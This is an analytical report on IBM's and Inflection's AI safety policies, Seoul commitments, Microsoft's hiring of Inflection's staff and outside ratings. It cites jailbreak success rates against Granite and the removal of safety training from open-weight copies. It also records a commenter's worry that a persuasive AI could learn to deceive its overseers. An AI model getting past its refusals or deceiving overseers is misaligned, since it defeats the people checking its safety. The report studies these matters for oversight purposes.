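Suppose a new Granite model scores 0.80 in six of the AttaQ classes but only 0.52 on violence. Its average is 0.76, so IBM holds the release. Going by the guide, the developers would probably write new seeds about violence, generate synthetic examples from them, fine-tune the model and repeat the test. If the violence score rises to 0.82, the average reaches 0.803, and IBM can publish the weights and recommend that customers use Guardian. IBM doesn't specify in its documents who signs off on the new result, whether anyone can grant an exception, or whether a serious finding from the red-teamers would delay a model that had passed AttaQ.

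A developer with a safety framework would first look at the answers behind the 0.52. If the model had written graphic threats, the framework might not apply, because a threatening message is not a severe risk. IBM's threshold is stricter in this case. If the model had given plausible instructions for making a chemical weapon, the developer would have to find out how much they would help someone make one. It might ask chemists to compare the instructions with what a novice could find without the model, then check the result against its threshold for chemical weapons.

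If the result was above the threshold, raising the AttaQ score to 0.803 would not be enough. The developer would repeat the chemistry test on the retrained model and, because it planned to publish the weights, would also have experts try to undo the safety training before release. It could not rely much on a filter such as Guardian, because anyone running their own copy of the model can leave the filter out. If the experts still got dangerous help from the model, the developer could not publish the weights. It might be able to offer the model through its own cloud service, with a filter that customers could not switch off. If that still left too much risk, it would have to stop deploying and developing the model.

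For a model as small as Granite, this process would probably end at the chemists' comparison, with a finding that the model added little to what was already available. IBM could then publish that finding.

### What open weights change

IBM releases Granite under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the models. It told Stanford CRFM that it places no restrictions on how the open models behave, although it publishes advice on recommended and discouraged uses. Customers who use Granite through watsonx, IBM's cloud platform, must accept terms that prohibit mass surveillance and the creation of malware, among other things. IBM can suspend customers who break these terms, but by default it does not monitor what they type into the models, and it relies partly on them to report their own high-risk activities. IBM has no usage data for copies that people run on their own computers,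 and those users have no account that it could suspend.

If IBM discovers a problem after releasing a model, it can withdraw the model from watsonx, normally with at least 90 days' notice, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Since April 2026, IBM has added cryptographic signatures to new Granite models, so users can check that a copy came from IBM and that nobody has altered it. The signatures don't prevent someone from removing the safety training from their own copy.

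Open weights let outsiders examine the model without IBM's permission. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested Granite 4.1 8B, the model that scored 81.19 on AttaQ. Harmful requests made without any special technique succeeded 5.5% of the time. Six attack methods succeeded 46% of the time on average, ranging from 3.8% to 73.5%.

The researchers also fixed much of the problem by fine-tuning the model to make its refusals harder to get around. This reduced the average attack success rate to 1.9% and left the model's general abilities almost unchanged. IBM could use the same method in a future release. The result is good evidence for IBM's argument that openness helps people find and repair flaws. But the 46% figure suggests that a malicious user would often get past the original model's refusals without retraining it. Because the researchers measured only whether attacks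 worked, it is again unclear how much real help the answers would give.

Outsiders could test Granite for severe risks in the same way, ideally before release. IBM already gives its commercial launch partners the finished weights about a week before each release, and it could give them to a specialist tester too, preferably earlier.

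## Inflection as a frontier developer and its 2023 safety policy

Unlike IBM, which has mostly built small models, Inflection set out to build some of the largest in the world. By November 2023, it ranked its best model second to OpenAI's GPT-4. It had also published a safety policy by then, almost seven months before it signed the Seoul commitments.

### Money, chips and a chatbot

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, founded Inflection in early 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a social purpose alongside profit, and recruited people who had worked at DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta.

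Inflection released its first product, a free chatbot for conversation and advice called Pi, in May 2023. Suleyman made a point of stressing how limited it was. Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, found this jarring when most rival start-ups were advertising how capable their software was.

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from a round led by Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, bringing its total funding to $1.525 billion, according to the company's announcement. VentureBeat reported that the round valued Inflection at $4 billion. In Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*, Suleyman said most of the money would go on a cluster of 22,000 H100s, then Nvidia's standard chip for training AI. Inflection believed this would be the largest AI cluster in the world, ahead of Meta's, which had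 16,000 chips.

More than 3,500 of the cluster's H100s were already running by late June, when Inflection, Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave used them to set the fastest time, 11 minutes, for training a language model on MLPerf, a standard speed test (Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023)).

### Three models in nine months

Inflection AI's technical memo *Inflection-1* (2023) introduced the model behind Pi. The model scored 72.7% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 78.3% for the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 and 86.4% for GPT-4. The model was worse than GPT-3.5 at writing code, which the memo attributed to Pi not needing that skill.

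Inflection's next model, Inflection-2, came five months later. The company trained it on 5,000 H100s, using about 10²⁵ operations, and reported that it beat PaLM 2 on most standard benchmarks and trailed only GPT-4 on MMLU. In *Inflection-2* (2023), the company called the model "the second most capable LLM in the world today" and invited engineers to join "as we scale 100x from here". At the peak speed Inflection had quoted for its full cluster, repeating the training run would have taken about five days, and a run 100 times larger about 17 months. If Inflection meant "100x" literally, it would probably have had to buy many more chips.

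Inflection-2.5 followed on 7 March 2024. In *Inflection-2.5* (2024), Inflection AI claimed that the model achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of its training compute. The compute figure is uncertain because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. Willison (2024), in *8th March 2024*, said he hadn't known it was public, and The Decoder described it as an estimate. The Decoder also noted that Inflection had used a more complex prompting method for its own model on MMLU. Still, Willison thought that if the claim held, Inflection-2.5 belonged in GPT-4's class, along with new models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

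These models are all weak by 2026 standards, but they put Inflection at or very near the frontier of the time. On a strict reading of the Seoul definition, a model that trails GPT-4 does not "match" the most advanced models, but that reading would also have excluded Google and Anthropic for most of 2023. Governments did not treat the frontier as a single company. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including Inflection.

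Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4. Judging by its own benchmark results, Inflection had not announced such a model by March 2024. When IBM and seven other companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Under that wording, IBM's commitments would apply to a new Granite model that outperformed the last one, even if it was far from the frontier. The Seoul signatories went back to a comparison with the whole industry.

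### The nine areas of the policy

Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Six had done so by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection's policy is dated 30 October, and the government added it to the same list as those six. It covers some of the government's areas in much more detail than others.

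The first area was responsible capability scaling, meaning how a company controls risk as it builds more capable models. In *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), Inflection AI promised "a disciplined, phased approach" of steadily increasing the size of its models and checking that they were safe at each step. It did not define a step or describe the check. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had been more specific, suggesting that companies set risk thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The government intended this guidance for companies at the cutting edge and considered capability scaling policies unsuitable for anyone else.

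Inflection was more specific about model evaluations and red-teaming. It wanted the industry to replace "launch and iterate" with "iterate and launch". An in-house safety team reviewed each candidate model, and a model that failed Inflection's internal standards could not launch. Those standards covered harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content, "among others". The team did not answer to the product or technical teams and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Inflection's account of who can block a model is clearer than anything IBM has published about Granite. But Inflection did not say whom the safety team reported to, or what would happen if Suleyman disagreed with it.

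The red-teamers included outside specialists. Mental health professionals tested how the models handled sensitive conversations, and a separate effort examined whether the models posed a biosecurity risk. The biosecurity work is the part of the policy most relevant to the Seoul commitments, but Inflection did not describe the method or the result.

After launch, the safety team monitored use around the clock. Automated "tripwires" alerted on-call staff to unusual patterns, such as a systematic attempt to get around the model's safety rules, and the team could block the people responsible. Inflection could do this because it kept its models on its own systems, whereas IBM cannot do the same for downloaded copies of Granite.

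The other six areas were thinner:

- **Training data.** The legal team and the chief executive reviewed all data, but Inflection did not describe removing material that might teach a model dangerous skills, which was the main purpose of the government's question.
- **Security.** Inflection restricted access to data and code. It withheld most other details for security reasons and called its measures "competitive with the best standards in the field".
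- **Reporting.** A public web page explained the company's approach to safety and listed known limitations of its models.
- **Vulnerabilities.** A closed pilot programme invited security researchers to report flaws, including new ways of manipulating the model through prompts.
- **Research.** Inflection was hiring researchers to study the psychological and social effects of personal AI, and it supported an international panel on AI safety modelled on the one for climate change.
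- **AI-generated material.** The company was talking to others about common standards for watermarks, with child safety as a priority.

In a comment on So8res's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Matthew Gray thought Inflection had overlooked the main danger of its own product. Gray agreed that the company was saying the right things about red-teaming and security. But an AI built to understand human psychology could also be good at changing what people think and do, and Gray worried that it might learn to deceive the people overseeing it. Gray found no research on that risk in the policy. Inflection's planned psychology research might have covered some of it, though the company presented that work mainly as a way to make a better companion. By March 2024 Pi had six million monthly users and conversations averaged 33 minutes, so persuasion was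 arguably a more immediate risk for Inflection than biological weapons.

### How close the policy comes to a safety framework

The policy has a rule about what happens when a model fails, which many corporate statements on AI lack, but it sets no threshold for severe risks. Inflection named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks but did not say what level of any of them it would refuse to accept. Its launch standards were internal, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had met them. IBM's documentation includes a public pass mark, but it applies only to ordinary harms.

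The policy also has no condition for stopping development. If Inflection had trained a model ten times larger than Inflection-2, and its specialists had found that the model gave a novice real help with growing a dangerous virus, the safety team would presumably have kept it out of Pi. But the weights would still have been on Inflection's servers, where someone could steal them, and the policy would not have prevented the company from starting an even larger training run. Inflection knew about the risk of theft, because it warned in the policy that others could easily repurpose a leaked model. It specified the consequence of a failed safety check only for launches, though its promise to check safety "at each step" could be read generously to mean that scaling would stop too.

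This gap was common in October 2023. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, found that of the other six companies, only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. Inflection did not mention preparing one.

The policy predates the Seoul commitments, so it would be unfair to fault it for not meeting them. But if Inflection had wanted to keep the commitments it made at Seoul by revising this policy, it would have had a reasonable start on most of the eight paragraphs.

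| Seoul paragraph | What the 2023 policy contained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assessing risk | Safety review and red-teaming before launch, partly by outsiders | Assessment before or during training |
| II. Thresholds | Unpublished internal standards | Thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples |
| III. Mitigations | Monitoring, blocking of users, restricted access to data and code | A link between levels of risk and safeguards |
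| IV. Reaching a threshold | No launch for a model that fails | A rule for halting development |
| V. Investment | Plans for more specialist red-teaming, support for common standards | Work on defining thresholds |
| VI. Accountability | A safety team with power over launches | Staff numbers, budget, reporting lines |
| VII. Transparency | A public list of known limitations | Results of safety tests |
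| VIII. Outside involvement | External red-teamers and security researchers | Any outside judgement of the policy itself |

Inflection was in a better position on the "current best practices" that precede the numbered paragraphs. In AGORA's copy, that list matches the eight White House commitments almost item for item, so Inflection had already agreed to nearly all of it in July 2023. The thresholds and the promise to halt were new to Inflection, and its policy lacked both. METR does not count the policy as a safety framework, which seems right.

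### What became of the promises

Inflection described several parts of the policy as unfinished and announced what would come next. It most often promised a detailed paper on safety. In the June 2023 memo on Inflection-1, it wrote that it would explain Pi's safety training "in a separate memo". A month later, Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) mentioned a "forthcoming paper". By October, the company was calling an in-depth technical safety paper its "next milestone".

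Neither of the next two model announcements includes such a paper or refers to one. The Inflection-2 announcement, published three weeks after the policy, has one paragraph on safety, with no test results. Inflection released Inflection-2.5 to all Pi users on the day it announced the model. In that announcement, it praised Pi's "extraordinary safety standards" but again gave no results. These omissions also seem inconsistent with the policy's plan to release safety documentation with each new model, although Inflection may have put some on its safety page. The company followed through better on reporting capabilities. In June it had promised a memo on a model in the same compute class as PaLM 2 and GPT-4, and the Inflection-2 announcement largely provided this.

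The bug bounty had the firmest deadline. Inflection intended to open the closed pilot more widely to the public before the end of 2023, but a web search found no public programme.

Wider testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was "now underway" in October 2023. Inflection may have completed it privately, but it reported no findings with either model. Inflection's later *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy*, last updated in December 2025, names eleven areas in which Pi has specific safety protocols. They include violent extremism, elections and child safety, but none is dedicated to weapons or cyberattacks. The list is only weak evidence about testing, because one of the eleven areas is the catch-all "harmful content".

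The research on how personal AI affects people was due at the start of 2024. In the March announcement, Inflection reported that about 60% of Pi's weekly users returned the following week and that one in ten conversations lasted more than an hour. It presented these figures as signs of success and did not discuss whether conversations that long were good for people.

Later that month Microsoft hired most of the people who would have done this work. Their departure could explain why there is so little record of the research and the weapons testing, but the bug bounty was due before they left.

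Inflection's safety work has continued most visibly in mental health. The company wrote its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* to comply with California's law on companion chatbots. In it, Inflection describes running its own tests for answers that might encourage self-harm and interrupting dangerous conversations. There is some outside evidence that this works. In *AI Safety*, White quotes a Northeastern University study in which Inflection's Pi was the only model that gave users only sources of help in both test cases. White runs Inflection and the study had only two cases, but the company never published a comparable result for biological risk.

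## Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's leadership and the company that remained

On 19 March 2024, twelve days after Inflection released Inflection-2.5, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the company's three founders. Mustafa Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new organisation for consumer products and research, and Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. The third founder, Reid Hoffman, already sat on Microsoft's board of directors.

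Most of the staff went with them. Robison noted in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* (2024) that Microsoft mentioned only "several members" of the team, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported that Inflection had 70 employees and Microsoft hired most of them. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later investigated and concluded that almost the whole team had moved. The exact number is not public because the CMA removed it from the full text of its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft told the CMA that some employees had stayed or joined other companies.

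### What Microsoft paid for

Early reports put the payment at about $650 million. The two companies then confirmed the details to Fast Company: $620 million for a licence to Inflection's technology and $33 million for a waiver of legal claims. The CMA left the sums out of its decision but described five connected parts of the deal:

- Microsoft made individual job offers to Inflection's employees.
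- Inflection licensed its intellectual property to Microsoft as it stood in March 2024. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the technology and license it to others.
- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and loosened the conditions on how Inflection could spend it.
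- Some of the people who had moved to Microsoft would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

Explanations of the licence vary. Fast Company described it as the right to sell access to Inflection's model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. Sean White, who replaced Suleyman as Inflection's chief executive, said in a March 2025 interview with Tech Brew, *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, that Microsoft could now train models with hundreds of billions of parameters because it had licensed Inflection's code. These explanations are compatible, but Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models and hardly needed another one to resell, so much of the fee was probably for the team.

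Inflection used the money to repay investors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024), Greylock, Dragoneer and some others would get 1.5 times what they had put in. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* gives 1.1 times for the $1.3 billion round of 2023, and reports that investors also kept their shares. Repaying all the money Inflection had raised at those multiples would cost nearly $1.8 billion, so the fee alone can't have covered it. Inflection presumably added money it had not yet spent, or repaid only some of its investors.

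### Why it was not formally an acquisition

A company normally acquires another by buying its shares or its business, including its products, customers and contracts. Microsoft had invested in Inflection in 2023, but in March 2024 it bought neither new shares nor the business. Inflection kept its name, its chatbot Pi, Pi's user data and ownership of its models.

Robison thought it "impossible to imagine" Microsoft buying Inflection outright without a challenge from regulators, who were already examining its partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft instead told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, because it had already built its own assistant, Copilot. Both explanations could be right, since a company that wants only the team has little reason to buy the rest and may also avoid a merger review by leaving it.

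Inflection lost much of its computing power and the people who had built its models, both of which it needed to stay near the frontier. The CMA found that Microsoft had also acquired computing clusters connected with the deal. A Bloomberg story reprinted by Daily Maverick reported that Inflection was trying to offload some of its remaining capacity and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave, which had helped build its cluster. Four months earlier, Inflection had been recruiting engineers to scale its models up a hundredfold.

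Inflection may have been struggling to keep up even before the deal. A party whose name the CMA redacted told it about challenges in getting Pi to the standard needed to compete with leading models. Microsoft argued that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for developing new models because Pi had too few users. On this evidence, Microsoft's offer may have hastened a retreat that Inflection would have had to make anyway.

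### Whether a team amounts to a business

From 24 April to 9 May 2024, the CMA asked for comments on the deal, and on 16 July it opened a formal merger inquiry. It cleared the deal on 4 September, having decided that it counted as a merger under British law but did not threaten competition. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) lists no later proceedings.

To have power over the deal, the CMA had to show that Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise". British law defines this as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so an enterprise need not be a legal company. The CMA relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling about the ferry operator SeaFrance, which distinguishes an enterprise from "bare assets" such as equipment or individual workers. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring people and buying technology separately on the open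 market, and whether any extra benefit came from those people and that technology having already worked together at Inflection.

The team Microsoft hired from Inflection already had shared projects, code and habits of working, which seventy equally good engineers from seventy different companies would have lacked.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets:

- Each employee had resigned and accepted an offer individually, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted theirs.
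- Inflection still controlled Pi and its technology, so its commercial future was not in Microsoft's hands.
- The people who moved were working on Copilot, and Microsoft had not continued Inflection's business model.

The CMA looked at the outcome and concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. This was not ordinary recruitment, because Microsoft made the offers after signing the agreement in which Inflection and its shareholders waived their claims. Nearly everyone moved and continued Inflection's work on consumer AI under Microsoft's name. The support agreement also counted against Microsoft, since Inflection's new employees needed help from the people who had left.

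The CMA also considered whether acquiring the team and its know-how, without the licence, would have been enough to bring the deal within its powers. It reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete, so intellectual property is unlikely to keep its value unless skilled people keep developing it, which puts the team "at the core" of any business that develops models. In its summary, the CMA concluded only that acquiring such a team "may" fall within its powers even if nothing else changes hands, but later in the decision it stated more firmly that acquiring Inflection's core team and know-how "would be sufficient in itself".

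This is the clearest official answer to the question, but it has not been tested much. Microsoft acquired a licence as well as hiring the team, so the CMA did not have to decide whether hiring a team alone would count as a merger. The CMA also applied the low standard of a first-phase inquiry, which requires only that it "may be" the case that a merger has occurred. Microsoft had little reason to appeal once it had clearance.

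The CMA's jurisdiction also depended on how it counted Microsoft's market share. The merged businesses needed a share of at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK. Copilot and Pi each had no more than 5% of British web visits to chatbots. The CMA reached a combined share of 60–70% by including ChatGPT, reasoning that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it material influence over the company.

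The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi ranked tenth of fourteen chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, well behind the ninth, and its share was not growing. Many rival developers were unfamiliar with Inflection or had never assessed it. Inflection's main selling point was emotional intelligence, but the CMA thought others could copy this if customers came to want it.

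The CMA nevertheless found Pi's general intelligence and accuracy "broadly comparable" to those of many competitors. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI by what a model can do, so a company with few users can still develop frontier AI.

### The European Union, Germany and the United States

The deal was too small for the European Commission to review under its normal rules. Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation lets member states refer smaller deals to the Commission, and seven referred this one. On 3 September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review under its own law. All seven withdrew their requests, and the European Commission (2024) announced on 18 September that it would not take a decision.

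The Commission still regarded the agreements as a "structural change in the market that amounts to a concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger, according to a statement quoted in The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024). It reasoned that the "new Inflection" would move to a different activity, providing AI to businesses. ACM, the Dutch competition authority, which was among those that withdrew, warned that deals below the notification thresholds can still harm consumers, for example when a dominant company buys a small but growing rival.

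Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then examined whether it could review the deal. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), published on 29 November, it concluded that hiring the workforce and licensing the key technology amounted to a "de facto takeover". Until recently the authority had not thought it could deal with such cases under merger law, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025).

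The authority still had to drop the case. Inflection's German turnover was too low for the ordinary test, as Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) explains. German law also covers takeovers worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany. This deal was large enough, but Pi had too few German users to meet the second condition. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, has since proposed lowering the threshold to €300 million and considering a company's potential business in Germany (Noerr's *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*).

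In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, opened a review in June 2024. It was still pending in March 2025, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog. The FTC does not appear to have announced an outcome, so it is unclear whether the review is still open.

All three European authorities therefore considered the deal a merger in substance, but none stopped it. The Commission and the German authority based their views on the hiring and the agreements together, and only the CMA said the team alone would have been enough. All three applied competition law, which does not settle whether a company's safety promises transfer with its staff.

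### Signing in Seoul nine weeks later

Inflection signed the Seoul commitments after all this had begun. The order of events was as follows:

- **19 March 2024:** Microsoft announces the hiring, and White becomes Inflection's chief executive.
- **24 April:** The CMA begins asking for comments on the deal.
- **20 May:** White announces a new leadership team and a focus on business customers.
- **21 May:** The British and South Korean governments announce the Seoul commitments, with Inflection among the signatories.

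Inflection AI therefore made the commitments after Suleyman had left. In a November 2024 press release, the company described itself as having been "refounded" under White in March, which would make the refounded company the signatory. The British government could have known what had happened, since the CMA was already looking into whether Inflection's business had moved to Microsoft.

Inflection's signature was still reasonable at the time. In *Redefining the Future of AI* (2024), his announcement of 20 May, White claimed that Inflection had the world's best empathetic language model and that it was "in the top 5 of most competent LLMs". He gave no source for the ranking, but the claim was not absurd, since Inflection-2.5 was less than three months old and had come close to GPT-4 on the company's own tests. It was much less clear who would build the next model. White's first three appointments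 were chiefs of technology, operations and product. The post does not mention the summit, the commitments or anyone responsible for safety.

The UK government press release quotes Hoffman on Inflection's behalf, not White. Hoffman calls the commitments "a crucial step forward in managing the most severe risks of advanced AI", and the quotation ends there. In the next paragraph, an unnamed speaker applauds the two governments and looks forward to discussing "our safety framework alongside other companies" at the French summit. A quotation from the chief executive of Zhipu.ai follows.

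The quotation mark is probably a mistake. It has no matching opening mark, and other quotations in the release, such as OpenAI's, run over two paragraphs without repeating the speaker's name. If the mark is in the right place, Hoffman's quotation had already ended, and the paragraph belongs to someone whose name is missing. That speaker may have come from Mistral AI, Naver or Samsung, the three signatories not quoted elsewhere in the release.

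So Hoffman probably did say it, but the sentence is not clearly a definite promise from Inflection. "Our safety framework" could mean a new document or the policy that Inflection had published in October 2023. The text Inflection signed is better evidence that it owed a framework.

### The move to business customers

Inflection had been considering a service for business customers before the deal. The CMA found a few internal documents about it from early 2024, but the service was secondary to Pi. It became the main business under White.

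Inflection kept Pi running, although Robison had described it as "soon-to-be-extinct". On 26 August 2024 the company announced a limit on how many messages free users could send, to reduce the strain on its chips while it developed the business service. It also let users export their conversations. White told Tech Brew that Inflection had kept Pi partly because of its duties as a public benefit corporation, and partly as an example of what its models could do.

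Inflection launched its business service on 7 October 2024, as announced in White's *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise* (2024). The system used a new generation of models, Inflection 3.0, and ran on Intel's Gaudi 3 chips. Intel planned to use it internally and expected to be an early customer. Inflection also opened a commercial API, which let developers pay to build the models into their own products. According to White, hundreds of people were paying for it by March 2025.

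The main attraction for large companies was control, because a customer could own its fine-tuned version of the model and run it on its own machines. White gave the example of a wealth-management company that cannot let its data leave its network.

This changes what Inflection can do about misuse. The round-the-clock monitoring in its 2023 policy depended on all use of the models going through Inflection's systems. If a customer runs the model inside a closed network, Inflection presumably can't see what users type. The risk is smaller than with IBM's Granite models, because Inflection knows its customers and has contracts with them. But the customer would be responsible for most of the monitoring, and White's launch post covers safety only as the security of the customer's data.

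White also bought two small companies. BoostKPI brought expertise in data analysis, and Jelled.ai worked with email, accounting and other office systems. In a partnership with UiPath, which makes software for automating office tasks, Inflection's model interprets a request and UiPath's more predictable software carries it out.

### Leaving the race for larger systems

In November 2024, White told TechCrunch that Inflection would not try to compete with companies building systems of 100,000 chips. Inflection had planned its own cluster of 22,000 chips only 17 months earlier. When Tech Brew asked about this in March 2025, White cited systems of 500,000 and a million chips as examples of what Inflection would not try to match.

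White wanted to correct the impression that Inflection had stopped making models. He said the company was "still generating new system models", with more parameters than its earlier ones and competitive scores. Its chief technology officer had just announced a new family. White rejected a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. He called the race a distraction and preferred to build tools that help people and organisations.

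It is less clear how Inflection makes the new models. Training a model from scratch requires a great deal of computing power, while adapting an existing one requires much less. White's description fits either method. Inflection for Enterprise depends mostly on fine-tuning, but White also said the company could still train models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

In the same interview, White described Inflection as one of seven companies leading in "building these frontier models". He was explaining why he had joined, so he may have been describing the company as it was in early 2024. But he gave the interview a month after the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Inflection had given up trying to build the largest systems, yet he did not say that it had left that group or that its models were below the frontier.

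### Inflection's status in 2026

Inflection is still a separate company. White told Tech Brew that it was independent, and the CMA treated it as a third party after the deal. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Inflection AI* listed it as a private company in Palo Alto, California, with White as chief executive and Pi as its product. The article also listed 70 employees, but that figure is from 2024 and matches the staff before most of them left. Investors who kept their shares would still own part of the company, and Microsoft, which invested before the deal, may be one of them.

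White's answer from March 2025 is still the best evidence that Inflection trains models, but it is now old. Even if the company has continued training them, a model that was competitive then would be far below the frontier in December 2026 without major improvements.

METR's running list still includes Inflection among the signatories that have not published a safety framework. White did not mention the commitments in the October 2024 launch post, four months before the deadline, or in the Tech Brew interview a month after it. Inflection has explained its change of business to customers and journalists, but it does not appear to have publicly explained how the change affects its Seoul commitments.

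## How outside assessors rated the two companies

Neither IBM nor Inflection has published a safety framework, but outside assessors have graded both companies on their commitments and transparency. IBM's scores vary widely. It has the highest score ever given by one transparency index, a middling score on its White House commitments, and very probably an F on its Seoul commitments. Inflection scored poorly each time, and much of the credit it got was for a policy written before most of its staff left.

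### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, assessed most directly whether each signatory had kept the Seoul commitments. It used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether the sixteen original signatories had adopted policies for evaluating "red line" risks by the 10 February 2025 deadline. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results nine days later. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the promise.

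Some of those ten had published something. For example, the announcement names Meta among the ten, although Meta had a framework. It also describes the risk thresholds of all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague. The tracker's ratings therefore depended on what the policies contained as well as whether they existed, so a company could publish on time and still fall short.

The Midas Project's announcement does not give IBM's or Inflection's grade, but both probably received an F. Neither company had a threshold to grade, and the number of Fs matches a later count of signatories without a framework. METR credited twelve signatories with a framework in December 2025. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had joined after Seoul, so ten of the original sixteen had published one and six had not: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.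 The Midas Project also gave six Fs. The match could be a coincidence, since the two counts are ten months apart, and the Midas Project may have given IBM some credit for its newsroom post.

Eight signatories have no framework, including 01.ai and MiniMax, which joined later. The total is seven if IBM's post counts as a framework.

An F on the tracker means the assessors judged a company's document to be missing or inadequate. The tracker covered every original signatory, including those without a frontier model, so an F does not show that a company was building anything dangerous.

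### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues examined an earlier set of eight commitments, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence up to 31 December 2024, accepting only what the companies had published themselves. Two scorers worked separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

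IBM satisfied 16 of the indicators (53.3%) and Inflection 11 (36.7%). Scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. IBM came seventh, behind the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. The other companies that signed alongside Inflection in July 2023 all scored at least 66.7%.

The paper has two versions with the same company scores but slightly different averages. The abstract of the full version, which has appendices explaining each score, gives an average of 53%, while the abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%. Both versions also give two averages for the protection of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. These differ because the text lists Palantir at zero, while the full version's table lists it at 100%.

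The full version gives these scores for each commitment:

| Commitment | IBM | Inflection | Average of all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 50% | 25% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 0% | 50% | 34% |
| Watermarking | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 86% | 43% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 50% | 50% | 55% |
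| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 35% |

The perfect scores for watermarking mean very little, because the commitment covers audio and images, and the researchers gave all four points by default to companies whose main models produced neither. Without those points, IBM would have 12 out of 26 (46%) and Inflection 7 out of 26 (27%).

IBM sells security services, but it scored zero for model weights because the researchers found no clear statement that it used the same practices when training Granite. Securing weights matters less for a developer that gives its finished models away, though a thief could still take a model before IBM had finished testing it. IBM has since told Stanford CRFM that it keeps its models in an access-controlled store with an audit trail.

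Inflection, which kept its models on its own systems, had a stronger reason to protect its weights. Wang and colleagues did not count its promise to restrict access to data and code, because they wanted a statement specifically about the weights. Inflection may well have protected the weights without saying so, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that being fully open about security can weaken it.

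The scores most relevant to severe risks are for red-teaming and safety evaluations. To award the red-teaming points, the researchers wanted evidence that a company's own testers covered misuse, societal risks and national security, and a description of what outside testers did. IBM used volunteers and an outside firm, and Inflection commissioned experts, but neither had published enough detail to earn a point. Inflection's work on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks did not earn the point for coverage either, because its tests did not cover everything on the White House's list, which includes models copying themselves.

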